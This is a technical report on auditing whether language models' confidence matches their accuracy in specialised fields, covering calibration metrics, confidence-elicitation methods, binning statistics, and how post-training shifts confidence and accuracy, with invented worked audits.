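# Confidence-binned accuracy audits of language models in technical fields, and the effect of post-training on confidence and accuracy

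## The question and the terms it needs

A confidence-binned accuracy audit measures whether a language model is correct about as often as its confidence suggests. The auditor takes a set of questions from one technical field, such as medicine or structural engineering, records how sure the model is of each answer, sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, and counts the correct ones in each group. A user can then judge how far to trust the model's confidence in that field. These audits can also help test the common claim that post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, makes a model surer of its answers without making them any better.

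In a hypothetical case, a light beam rests on two supports and carries a weight at its middle. An engineer asks a model by what factor the sag will increase if the span doubles and nothing else changes. The right answer is eight, because the sag grows with the cube of the span. The model answers four and gives its confidence as 95%.

That is a bad mistake, but the engineer can learn almost nothing from it about whether 95% was too high. Even if the model's confidence is perfectly reliable, one in twenty of its 95% answers is wrong, and this may be one of them. If the model were right only 80% of the time when it reports 95%, an error would be four times as likely, so a single error on a randomly drawn question does count a little against the model. But people pick the examples they pass around because the answers are wrong, and anyone who searches long enough will find such errors even in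 a model whose confidence is perfectly reliable.

A few hundred answers are enough to distinguish a reliable model from an overconfident one. If a model gives 200 answers with 95% confidence and that confidence is reliable, it gets about 10 wrong, give or take about 3. A model whose true accuracy is 80% gets about 40 wrong, and chance will hardly ever account for a difference that large.

Real errors are just as uninformative one at a time. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), a test of language models on questions about over-the-counter medicines, records a wrong "yes" to a question about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day, and a correct "no" about another paracetamol dose, both with a confidence of 9 out of 10. Differences between models only show up over many answers. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*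 (2026), six models each answered about 1,270 questions and attached a probability to the option they chose. JEV 1.13 gave 877 answers a probability of 0.90 or more and got 15 of them wrong. Solar Decide gave 1,017 answers a probability that high and got 110 wrong. Answers at 0.90 or above should be wrong at most 10% of the time, and Solar Decide's 10.8% is barely over that limit, so how overconfident it was depends on how far above 0.90 its probabilities usually were.

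A few hundred questions is a rough minimum. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that with fewer, the usual error bars on language-model tests are much too small. An audit needs more questions than an ordinary test to avoid this problem, because it divides them into several groups and judges each group separately.

### Confidence, accuracy, calibration, overconfidence, discrimination

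Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that the auditor takes as the model's probability that its answer is correct. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. One source of confidence is the token probability of an answer, which is the probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Another is stated confidence, which the model gives in words or as a percentage when asked. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that the two are not interchangeable and that either can be reliable when the other is not. Assertiveness is how certain the wording sounds to a reader. "The factor is clearly four" is more assertive than "I think the factor is four", regardless of the confidence the model would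 assign to either.

Accuracy is the share of answers that a grader marks correct. Confidence plays no part in it.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Perfect calibration asks for this at every level, so that for any p between 0 and 1,

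P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p.

Because no audit has enough answers at exactly 0.83 to check the equation there, the auditor groups answers from an interval, say 0.80 to 0.90, into one bin and compares the bin's accuracy with its mean confidence. A reliability diagram plots these pairs, and a calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. The Brier score uses no bins. It averages the squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With few questions, sampling noise alone can produce a large ECE. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives an example with 100 business-ethics questions, on which the usual calculation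 gave four models calibration errors between 7% and 37%. A reader who ignored sampling noise could take all four figures as proof of miscalibration.

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy when the result is positive. A negative result is underconfidence. Across the question sets in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated 88% confidence on average and tended to be overconfident on some tasks, including logical reasoning. Because this measure compares two averages, errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a model states 0.9 confidence on half its answers and 0.5 on the other half, and is right on 70% of each half. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the difference is zero, even though its stated confidence is 0.2 too high on one half and 0.2 too low on the other.

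Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

Calibration does not guarantee discrimination. A model that gives 0.30 to every answer and is right on 30% of the questions is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. Nobody could use its confidence to choose which answers to check. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) make the general point in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that any model has a calibration error of exactly zero if it always gives its own overall accuracy as its confidence.

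A model can also rank problems usefully when its forecasts are poorly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its chance of settling open conjectures in geometric analysis and then try to settle them. On the 87 that remained after an audit of the list, the mean forecast was 0.617, but the model solved only 9, a rate of 0.103. The ranking was still of some use, since the model solved 2 of the 42 problems it had forecast at 0.50 to 0.59 and 3 of the 8 it had forecast at 0.80 to 0.89. The AUROC was 0.714, though this is a rough estimate because it rests on nine successes, several of which relied on a shared argument. The top bin holds a single problem, forecast at 0.90 and unsolved, so its accuracy of zero is uninformative. A mathematician with these results could keep the ranking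 and lower the forecasts. That would not help with the model that gives 0.30 to everything, because its forecasts don't rank the problems.

All of this holds only for a particular set of questions. Suppose a model gives 0.80 confidence to each of 500 answers, half in electrical engineering and half in history, and gets 65% of the engineering questions and 95% of the history questions right. It is calibrated over the whole set but overconfident by 0.15 in engineering. Matta and colleagues note that calibration on a benchmark does not guarantee calibration on any part of it, whether divided by topic or by difficulty. This is a reason to audit one field at a time, using questions from that field, called the domain slice. To find out whether a poor result is specific to the field or reflects the model in general, an auditor can add a matched control set of questions from outside the field, chosen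 to resemble the slice in difficulty, format or accuracy.

### How developers make a model

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They penalise the model more when it gave less probability to the token that came next. The expected penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the true ones, so there is some reason to expect a base model's token probabilities to reflect uncertainty accurately. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

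Everything after that is post-training, which often starts with instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, usually with the same kind of penalty as before. The model learns to treat a question as a request for an answer.

Preference tuning trains the model towards answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. A preferred answer need not be correct, because raters may also have liked its tone.

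Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the preference with an automatic check. The model attempts a problem, a program compares the final number with the known solution or runs the submitted code against tests, and the model receives a reward if its answer passes. In the basic form of RLVR, the reward doesn't depend on how confident the model was.

### Three claims in one

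The usual complaint about post-training is that confidence rises, accuracy does not, and calibration worsens. Each of these three claims can be true without the other two. In each of the invented cases below, the model gives every answer the same confidence.

| Confidence, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Confidence rises | Accuracy does not rise | Calibration worsens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
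| 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.60 → 0.80 | yes | no | no |
| 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.80 → 0.80 | no | yes | no |
| 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.60 → 0.75 | no | no | yes |
| 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.80 → 0.80 | yes | yes | no, it improves |
| 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.70 → 0.70 | yes | yes | yes |

People who make the complaint have the fifth and last row in mind, and they tend to forget the fourth. In the fourth row, a base model that is right 80% of the time gives a confidence of 0.50, which is badly underconfident. If post-training teaches it to give 0.80, its calibration becomes perfect with no gain in accuracy. So a rise in confidence alone is not evidence of harm. In this simple setting, with accuracy fixed, a rise widens the gap between confidence and accuracy only if the midpoint between the old and new confidence is above the accuracy. The midpoint is 0.65 against an accuracy of 0.80 in the fourth row, so the gap narrows, and 0.80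 against 0.70 in the fifth, so it widens.

In real models, too, some of the three statements can be true while others are false. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six openly available models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. In all six, the post-trained version was more accurate but worse calibrated, so on that exam the statement about accuracy is false and the one about calibration is true. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised accuracy and thereby narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, while AUROC stayed about the same. The gap shrank without the model's confidence scores becoming better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

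In some versions, the complaint is that post-training makes answers sound more certain. This is a claim about assertiveness, which has to be tested separately from numerical confidence because a model can drop every "I think" from its answers without any change in its token probabilities.

### Where the question came from

Researchers studied calibration in neural classifiers, programs that sort images or documents into categories, long before they studied it in chatbots. According to Guo and colleagues, researchers in 2005 had found such networks typically well calibrated on two-way choices, but this had changed by 2017. On a standard image set, a modern 110-layer network was more accurate than an old 5-layer one but much more overconfident. Work on language models followed around 2020. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, found the early models BERT and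 RoBERTa calibrated on classification tasks like those they had trained on. But Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested three text-generating models on question answering and found them poorly calibrated. Asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, one of these models, T5, gave "respiration" a probability that rounds to 1.00, though the answer is photosynthesis. The question about post-training dates from 2022 and 2023. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found large base models well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Versions with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but a single adjustment that flattened all their probabilities largely fixed this. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 then described worse calibration after RLHF than before it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026)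 also cites 2023 papers by Tian and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, among others, as evidence that training on human feedback can alter a model's stated confidence even when its performance improves. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) binned answers to medical licensing questions by token probability and found GPT-4 much better calibrated than GPT-3.5. Developers now rarely publish such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine more recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any.

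## How a confidence number is obtained from a model

An audit needs a number between 0 and 1 for every answer, and there are five common ways to get one. To compare them, suppose the engineer's beam question is multiple choice. If the span doubles, does the sag grow by a factor of (A) two, (B) four, (C) eight or (D) sixteen? The model picks B, which is wrong. The confidence figures for this example are invented.

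### The probability of the answer letter

The auditor gives the model the question with its lettered options, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and reads the probability of each letter as the next token. Some probability always goes to other tokens, so the auditor divides by the total for the four letters:

confidence in B = P(B) / [P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D)].

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.54 to B, 0.15 to C, and 0.03 each to A and D. These probabilities add up to 0.75, so the confidence in B is 0.54 / 0.75 = 0.72. The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer.

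The probability a model assigns to a multiple-choice answer can serve as its confidence because each option is a single token and all the options appear in the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues consider listing the options crucial. In free text, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer but split the probability between them, so neither probability measures the model's confidence that it was Washington. They also found that replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration, because even their largest model chose it too rarely. An auditor who adds that option to make a question harder therefore also distorts the confidence measurement.

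Dividing by the total can hide how little probability the answer letters received. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out that post-trained models often open a reply with "Certainly" or "Sure". If such words take 98% of the probability, the letters share the remaining 2%, and the confidence is calculated from tokens the model would hardly ever produce at that point. The total is therefore worth recording. Reasoning at length before answering causes a different problem, because the reasoning has often already determined the letter, whose probability is then close to 1.

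### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), which also works on free-text answers. After the model answers the question, the auditor shows it the question again with its answer as a "proposed answer" and asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. The confidence is the probability of the label for "True" divided by the sum of the two labels' probabilities. In the beam example, the model might give the "True" label 0.66 and the other 0.09, for a confidence of 0.66 / 0.75 = 0.88. Unlike the letter method, P(True) measures confidence in option B on its own rather than against the other three options, so the P(True) values of the four options need not add up to 1.

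In their tests on base models, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 0.5 when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding examples improved calibration more than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and worked mathematics than for short answers.

The term P(True) has since been used more loosely. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a score that the model writes out in a second call, without using token probabilities. Under this report's definitions, that score is a stated confidence.

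### Percentages and verbal categories

The simplest method is to ask the model, in the prompt, for an answer and the probability that it is correct, then read the number, such as 95%, from the reply. This needs no access to the model's internals, but the model generates the number like any other text, so the number need not match the token probabilities.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tests many ways of asking a model for its confidence. In one, the model gives several guesses with a probability for each, and the most probable guess counts as its answer. On science exam questions, GPT-3.5's expected calibration error was 0.234 when it gave one guess and 0.065 when it gave four. A possible explanation, drawn in the paper from research on people, is that considering alternatives reduces overconfidence.

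The auditor can also offer the model a list of verbal categories and convert its choice into a number. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used seven categories, from "very low" to "very high", and spaced them evenly from 0 to 1, which puts "high" at 0.83. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten and shows the model a range beside each, such as 0.8 to 0.9 for "Highly likely". The model gives these ratings on request, and they are separate from how assertive its answer sounds.

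The probability assigned to each expression can matter as much as which expression the model chooses. Tian and colleagues first took the probabilities from a survey in which 123 people said what probability each expression suggested to them. They then replaced those values with the model's actual accuracy for each expression on other questions. For GPT-4 on the science questions, this cut ECE from 0.148 to 0.028. The fitted values are useful to someone who wants a corrected confidence, but they are of little use for judging whether "likely" would mislead a reader who takes it at face value.

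### Agreement among repeated samples

Here the auditor asks the question several more times, with random sampling switched on, and uses the share of new answers that match the original as the confidence number. If the model works through the beam problem ten more times and arrives at B in six of them, its confidence in B is 0.60. The working makes a difference because, if the model wrote only a letter each time and the sampling followed its probabilities exactly, the share would approach the 0.72 from the letter method.

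Agreement works on closed models and on free text, provided the auditor has a rule for deciding when two differently worded answers are the same. Generating the extra answers takes time. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, measured 3.2 seconds per question for ten generations and 0.37 for one. The measure is also coarse, since with three extra samples it can take only four values.

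The more serious weakness is that a model can repeat a mistake every time. Meyer and colleagues sampled three extra answers to each of 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra answers agreed with the error. The same happened with two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight errors.

| Method | What the auditor reads | Confidence in B | Needs token probabilities? | Works on free text? |
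|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter | probabilities of A, B, C and D | 0.72 | yes | no |
| P(True) | probability of the label for "True" | 0.88 | yes | yes |
| Percentage | "95%" | 0.95 | no | yes |
| Verbal category | "high" | 0.83 | no | yes |
| Agreement | six matches in ten samples | 0.60 | no | yes, with a matching rule |

Real differences between methods can be just as large. Ni and colleagues applied several methods to Qwen3-8B, an open model, after training it further on mathematics. It answered 63.8% of the problems in five mathematics sets correctly. Its mean confidence was 0.980 by P(True), 0.974 when it stated a confidence with its answer, 0.736 by agreement and 0.717 by the token probabilities of the whole response. Overconfidence therefore ranged from 0.08 to 0.34 depending on the method. On factual questions, the model was right only 31.1% of the time, but token probability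 gave a mean confidence of 0.870, the highest of the three methods other than stated confidence. The choice of method can therefore also affect which field looks worse.

### Who appears to have written the answer

P(True) requires the auditor to show the model an answer and ask about it. An auditor can also collect percentages and verbal categories this way, rather than in the same reply as the answer. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's (the model's own). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether it matters if the answer appears in the user's turn or the assistant's.

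One study used questions from the MMLU exam and the post-trained versions of six open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. For every question, it presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and measured the model's confidence in that answer. In one condition, the option appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it. In the other, the user's turn contained both the question and the answer.

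Confidence was higher when the answer was placed in the assistant's turn, by an average of 15.8 percentage points with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with verbal categories. It rose for every model with every method, but the amount varied widely. With verbal categories, it rose by 46.1 points for the larger Qwen3 model and 2.5 for the larger Llama. The average differences were also positive on school mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options. For GPT-5.2, a closed model, confidence on MMLU rose by 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points with the three methods, respectively.

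Some extra confidence in one's own answer is reasonable, because an answer that a model chose is more likely to be right than one picked at random. But in the MMLU experiment, the researchers put all four options in the assistant's turn, so an option's placement there gave no information about whether it was correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect an ownership bias. Part of it may come from the wording of the prompts, because those for percentages and categories asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

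The correction they propose is to let the model answer as usual and then present its answer as part of the user's message when asking for confidence. This needs no retraining, and it works on closed models. It lowered average ECE on MMLU as follows:

| Method | Answer in the assistant's turn | Answer in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Verbal category | 0.501 | 0.240 |

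An error of 0.43 is still very large. The four options exclude each other, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%, but even with the answer in the user's turn the average total ranged from about 135% to 243%, depending on the method. It is also hard to predict from these results how much an ordinary audit would improve. Three of the four options were wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence in all of them would reduce ECE here. If a model judges only answers it chose itself and is right on 80% of them, the same reduction could make it underconfident. The tests without listed options partly address this concern, because the models judged one answer per question and ECE was still lower on average in the user's turn. All the tests used questions with definite answers, and most used open models.

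Whether to apply the correction depends on the purpose of the audit. An audit of what users see should leave the answer in the assistant's turn, because that is where the answer is when someone asks a chatbot "how sure are you?" during a conversation.

### Stated confidence against token probability

The advice to ask chat models for a percentage comes largely from Tian and colleagues. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and a Llama 2 chat model on three sets of factual questions, and found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' probabilities. On trivia questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.024 for stated percentages and 0.078 for its probabilities.

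The closed models did not offer token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by drawing ten answers and counting how often the most common one appeared. People often cite the result as showing that stated confidence is better than token probability, but for these models it compares stated confidence with agreement among sampled answers. Stated confidence was also not better in every case. Claude 1's stated percentages were worse calibrated than its estimated probabilities on the science questions, and Llama 2's were better calibrated on trivia but worse at ranking answers.

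Newer comparisons of stated confidence with agreement between repeated answers have mixed results. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement, although each model made fewer than ten errors. In Ni and colleagues' mathematics tests, agreement did better, with 0.904 against 0.723 for stated confidence. One possible reason is that a model makes different slips each time it attempts a long calculation but repeats the same factual error, so its wrong answers agree more often in trivia.

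Stated confidence does less well in studies that compare it with actual token probabilities. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that on expert-level physics questions, Llama-3-70B had an ECE of 0.470 for stated confidence and 0.255 for the probability of the first answer token. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) measured discrimination in four models that answered multiple-choice questions without extended reasoning. AUROC was 0.62 to 0.80 for the probabilities of the answer letters, 0.51 to 0.68 for stated numbers, and 0.53 to 0.65 for verbal categories.

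Kumaran then showed each model its earlier answer and had it decide whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence generally predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while the letter probabilities predicted both about equally well. Kumaran interprets this to mean that stated confidence mostly reflects how readily the model stands by an answer. That would explain why stated confidence can be informative but still a poor guide to correctness.

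A model's stated confidence and its option probabilities are also only weakly correlated on individual questions. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both in 30 open models and found an average correlation of 0.135.

This does not refute Tian and colleagues, whose main result was about calibration, while Kumaran's is about discrimination. But poor calibration is easier to correct afterwards than poor discrimination, so it makes sense to record token probabilities, when available, alongside the stated confidence.

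### Clustered and missing values

Models use very little of a percentage scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 reported 95 most often and was right on 85% of those answers. In an audit with ten equal-width bins, most answers therefore fall in the top one or two, so the reliability diagram has only a couple of well-supported points and each of the others is based on a few answers.

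Small models can be even worse. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven of them on 524 trivia questions, with hypotheses registered in advance. On average, 91.7% of the readable confidences were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a confidence below 50. The confidences separated right from wrong answers a little better than chance (AUROC 0.527 to 0.683), but almost entirely because of the few answers below the ceiling.

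A different scale may help a little. Dai and Wang got better results with a scale from 0 to 20 than with one from 0 to 100 in every model they tried. Their measure compares how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well the model does on the task, and a value of 1 means no information is lost. Switching to the 0 to 20 scale raised it from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did not spread out the reported numbers, because the models still gave numbers near the top.

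Some replies contain no readable confidence, and dropping them can bias the audit in either direction. In Cacioli's test, 18.8% of correct answers and 10.1% of wrong ones had no readable confidence. For a model that is right 70% of the time, dropping answers at those rates would lower the measured accuracy to about 68% and make the model look slightly more overconfident than it is.

Ni and colleagues' results contain a much larger distortion in the other direction. They calculated accuracy from all responses but ECE only from those with a valid confidence. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence averaged 0.997, its accuracy was 85.2%, and its ECE was 0.059. ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which would be 0.145 if these figures all described the same answers. The answers with a valid confidence must therefore have been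 at least 93.8% correct, and the model was wrong far more often on those without one. As a result, the ECE makes the model look much better calibrated than it was over the whole set. An audit should give the number of missing confidence values separately for right and wrong answers.

### When asking for confidence changes the answer

Asking for confidence in the same prompt as the question can change the model's answer. In an extreme case from Cacioli's test, most of the models got between 59% and 76% of the questions right when the prompt asked for a percentage. When the prompt listed ten verbal categories instead, accuracy fell to between 0.2% and 4.2% in five of the seven models. This second prompt told the models, before they had answered, to classify how likely "the answer above" was to be correct. Many probably replied with a category and never answered the question. *Causal Evidence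 that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* uses nearly the same wording, but in a separate call that shows the model its earlier answer.

With a sensible prompt, asking a model for its confidence can have a negligible effect on its accuracy. *Darmok* (2026), a study of cryptic crosswords, ran 463 clues through a Gemini and a Claude model with and without a request for confidence. Among the clues that a model completed both ways, accuracy differed by about 0.3 percentage points. Removing the request for an explanation as well lowered accuracy by 3.9 points for Gemini and 2.1 for Claude, though the drop for Claude could be chance. The effect was larger in Ni and colleagues' tests, where Qwen3-8B got 85.8% on one set of competition problems when it simply answered and 74.0% when it had to report a confidence together with its answer.

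The safest method is to collect the answers first, with the prompt that users would normally use, and ask for confidence in a second call. Asking for confidence then can't change the answers, but the confidence may differ from what the model would have given in the same reply as its answer. For GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, Tian and colleagues found an ECE of 0.068 when the model gave its answer and percentage together and 0.131 when it gave the percentage afterwards.

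An auditor can also ask for the model's confidence before it answers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that shows the model a mathematics problem and asks only how confident it is of solving it. The result is a forecast, since there is no answer yet to judge. Xu and colleagues asked models how many of ten questions they could answer and collected the answers separately. GPT-4o's ECE on expert-level physics fell from 0.434 to 0.211, but Llama-3-70B's ECE on college biology, where it was right 90% of the time, rose from 0.014 to 0.171. This method gives one number for ten questions, so an auditor cannot use it to sort single answers into bins.

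The wording of the request affects the confidence score even when the answer is fixed and the score is requested in a separate call. Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers again, once with a paraphrased request and once with a request for the probability that the answer was wrong. Scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. An auditor who tries several prompts and reports the one with the best calibration will make the model look better than it is, so auditors should fix the prompt before the audit begins and publish it with the results.

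## Sorting answers into bins and scoring the result

After the auditor collects and grades the answers, each question has a confidence, c, and an outcome, y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. All the scores in this section are calculated from c and y, on the assumption that the auditor graded every answer or a random sample of them.

### The formulas

If bin m holds nₘ of the n answers, then

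accₘ = (number of right answers in the bin) / nₘ

confₘ = (sum of the confidences in the bin) / nₘ.

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises plotting each point in a reliability diagram at the bin's mean confidence rather than at the middle of the interval. If nearly all the answers between 0.9 and 1.0 have a confidence of 0.98, plotting the point at 0.95 understates the model's overconfidence by 0.03.

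Two scores summarize the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy = Σ (nₘ / n) × (confₘ − accₘ).

ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so it cannot show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* therefore also reports the signed figure, overconfidence, following earlier work in psychology. ECE equals the absolute value of this figure when the gaps in all bins have the same sign.

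The other two scores use individual answers:

Brier score = (1 / n) × Σ (c − y)²

AUROC = (H + T/2) / (R × W).

R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers, so there are R × W ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. H is the number of these pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, and T is the number in which both answers have the same confidence.

An auditor also needs a rule for answers on a boundary, because models often give round numbers as their confidence. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) defines its bins so that a confidence of exactly 0.90 falls in the bin that ends at 0.90, while the diagrams in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* put it in the bin that starts there.

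### An invented audit of 200 questions

Suppose an auditor gives the same 200 structural engineering questions to a base model and to its post-trained version, then sorts the answers into three bins by confidence. An answer whose confidence falls on the boundary between two bins goes into the higher one. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy |
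|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.9 to 1.0 | 30 | 0.94 | 27 | 0.90 |
| Base | 0.7 to 0.9 | 80 | 0.80 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Base | below 0.7 | 90 | 0.46 | 37 | 0.41 |
| Post-trained | 0.9 to 1.0 | 120 | 0.96 | 84 | 0.70 |
| Post-trained | 0.7 to 0.9 | 50 | 0.80 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Post-trained | below 0.7 | 30 | 0.60 | 12 | 0.40 |

For the base model, the gaps are 0.04, 0.05 and 0.049, so ECE is (30 × 0.04 + 80 × 0.05 + 90 × 0.049) / 200 = 0.048. The same calculation for the post-trained model gives (120 × 0.26 + 50 × 0.20 + 30 × 0.20) / 200 = 0.236. The Brier scores and AUROCs below use the bin's mean confidence for every answer in it, because the table doesn't list individual answers.

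| Score | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Mean confidence | 0.668 | 0.866 |
| Overconfidence | 0.048 | 0.236 |
| ECE | 0.048 | 0.236 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.200 | 0.279 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.61 |

Confidence rose by about 20 percentage points, accuracy by one, and the gap between them grew almost fivefold.

The post-trained model was less accurate than the base model in all three bins, yet it got two more questions right overall. This is possible because the two models' bins hold different sets of questions. The post-trained model put 120 answers in the top bin, compared with the base model's 30, and many of the additional answers were to questions on which the base model had been less confident. The fall in top-bin accuracy from 90% to 70% is therefore a reason to trust a confidence of 0.95 less, but it does not show that the model knows less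 engineering.

The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a remainder that is small when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019, *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*). In the invented audit, the base model's score of 0.200 is 0.002 from calibration error and 0.197 from the remainder, with a small difference due to rounding. The post-trained model's score of 0.279 is 0.057 from calibration error and 0.222 from the remainder. About two-thirds of the increase therefore comes from worse calibration, which the auditor could correct by replacing each bin's confidence with its accuracy. The rest comes from weaker separation of right answers from wrong ones, which that replacement cannot fix.

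### How much one bin can show

The base model got 27 of 30 answers right in its top bin, but its true accuracy on such questions could easily be a little higher or lower than 90%. A Wilson interval gives a plausible range. With p for the observed accuracy, n for the number of answers in the bin and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 27 of 30, this gives about 0.74 to 0.97. For the post-trained model's 84 of 120, it gives about 0.61 to 0.77.

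The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly here. For 27 right answers out of 30, it runs from 0.79 to 1.01, although accuracy can't exceed 1. For 30 out of 30, it shrinks to a single point, which would imply that the model never errs, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.89 to 1. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 questions, the 95% textbook interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals came close to their target coverage even with far fewer questions.

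The auditor can conclude that the post-trained model is overconfident in its top bin. Its mean confidence there is 0.96, well above the interval for its accuracy, and the overconfidence is probably between 0.19 and 0.35. The base model's mean confidence of 0.94 lies inside its interval, so those 30 answers are compatible with perfect calibration. But they are also compatible with a true accuracy of 0.75, which would mean overconfidence of 0.19, so the auditor can't conclude that the base model is well calibrated in its top bin.

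With many bins, some 95% intervals will exclude their bin's mean confidence by chance, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. With ten well-filled bins, the probability of at least one such miss is about 40%. One stray point on a reliability diagram is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration unless the auditor chose that bin in advance.

All these intervals also assume that the answers are independent, but a model that misreads a bridge drawing may get all ten questions about it wrong. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of language models playing strategic games, compares Wilson intervals with intervals from resampling whole groups of related trials. For single models, the resampled intervals were typically about four times as wide. Answers in an engineering audit might be less strongly clustered, but questions that share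 a drawing or a case description should still count as one unit.

### Why small bins inflate ECE

If a bin holds ten answers from a perfectly calibrated model, each with a confidence of 0.5, the number of correct answers behaves like the number of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. Exactly five are correct only about a quarter of the time. Four or six correct answers give a gap of 0.1 between accuracy and confidence, three or seven give a gap of 0.2, and so on. The probability-weighted average gap is 0.12. The true gap is zero, but ECE counts a gap in either direction as positive, so chance errors add up instead of canceling.

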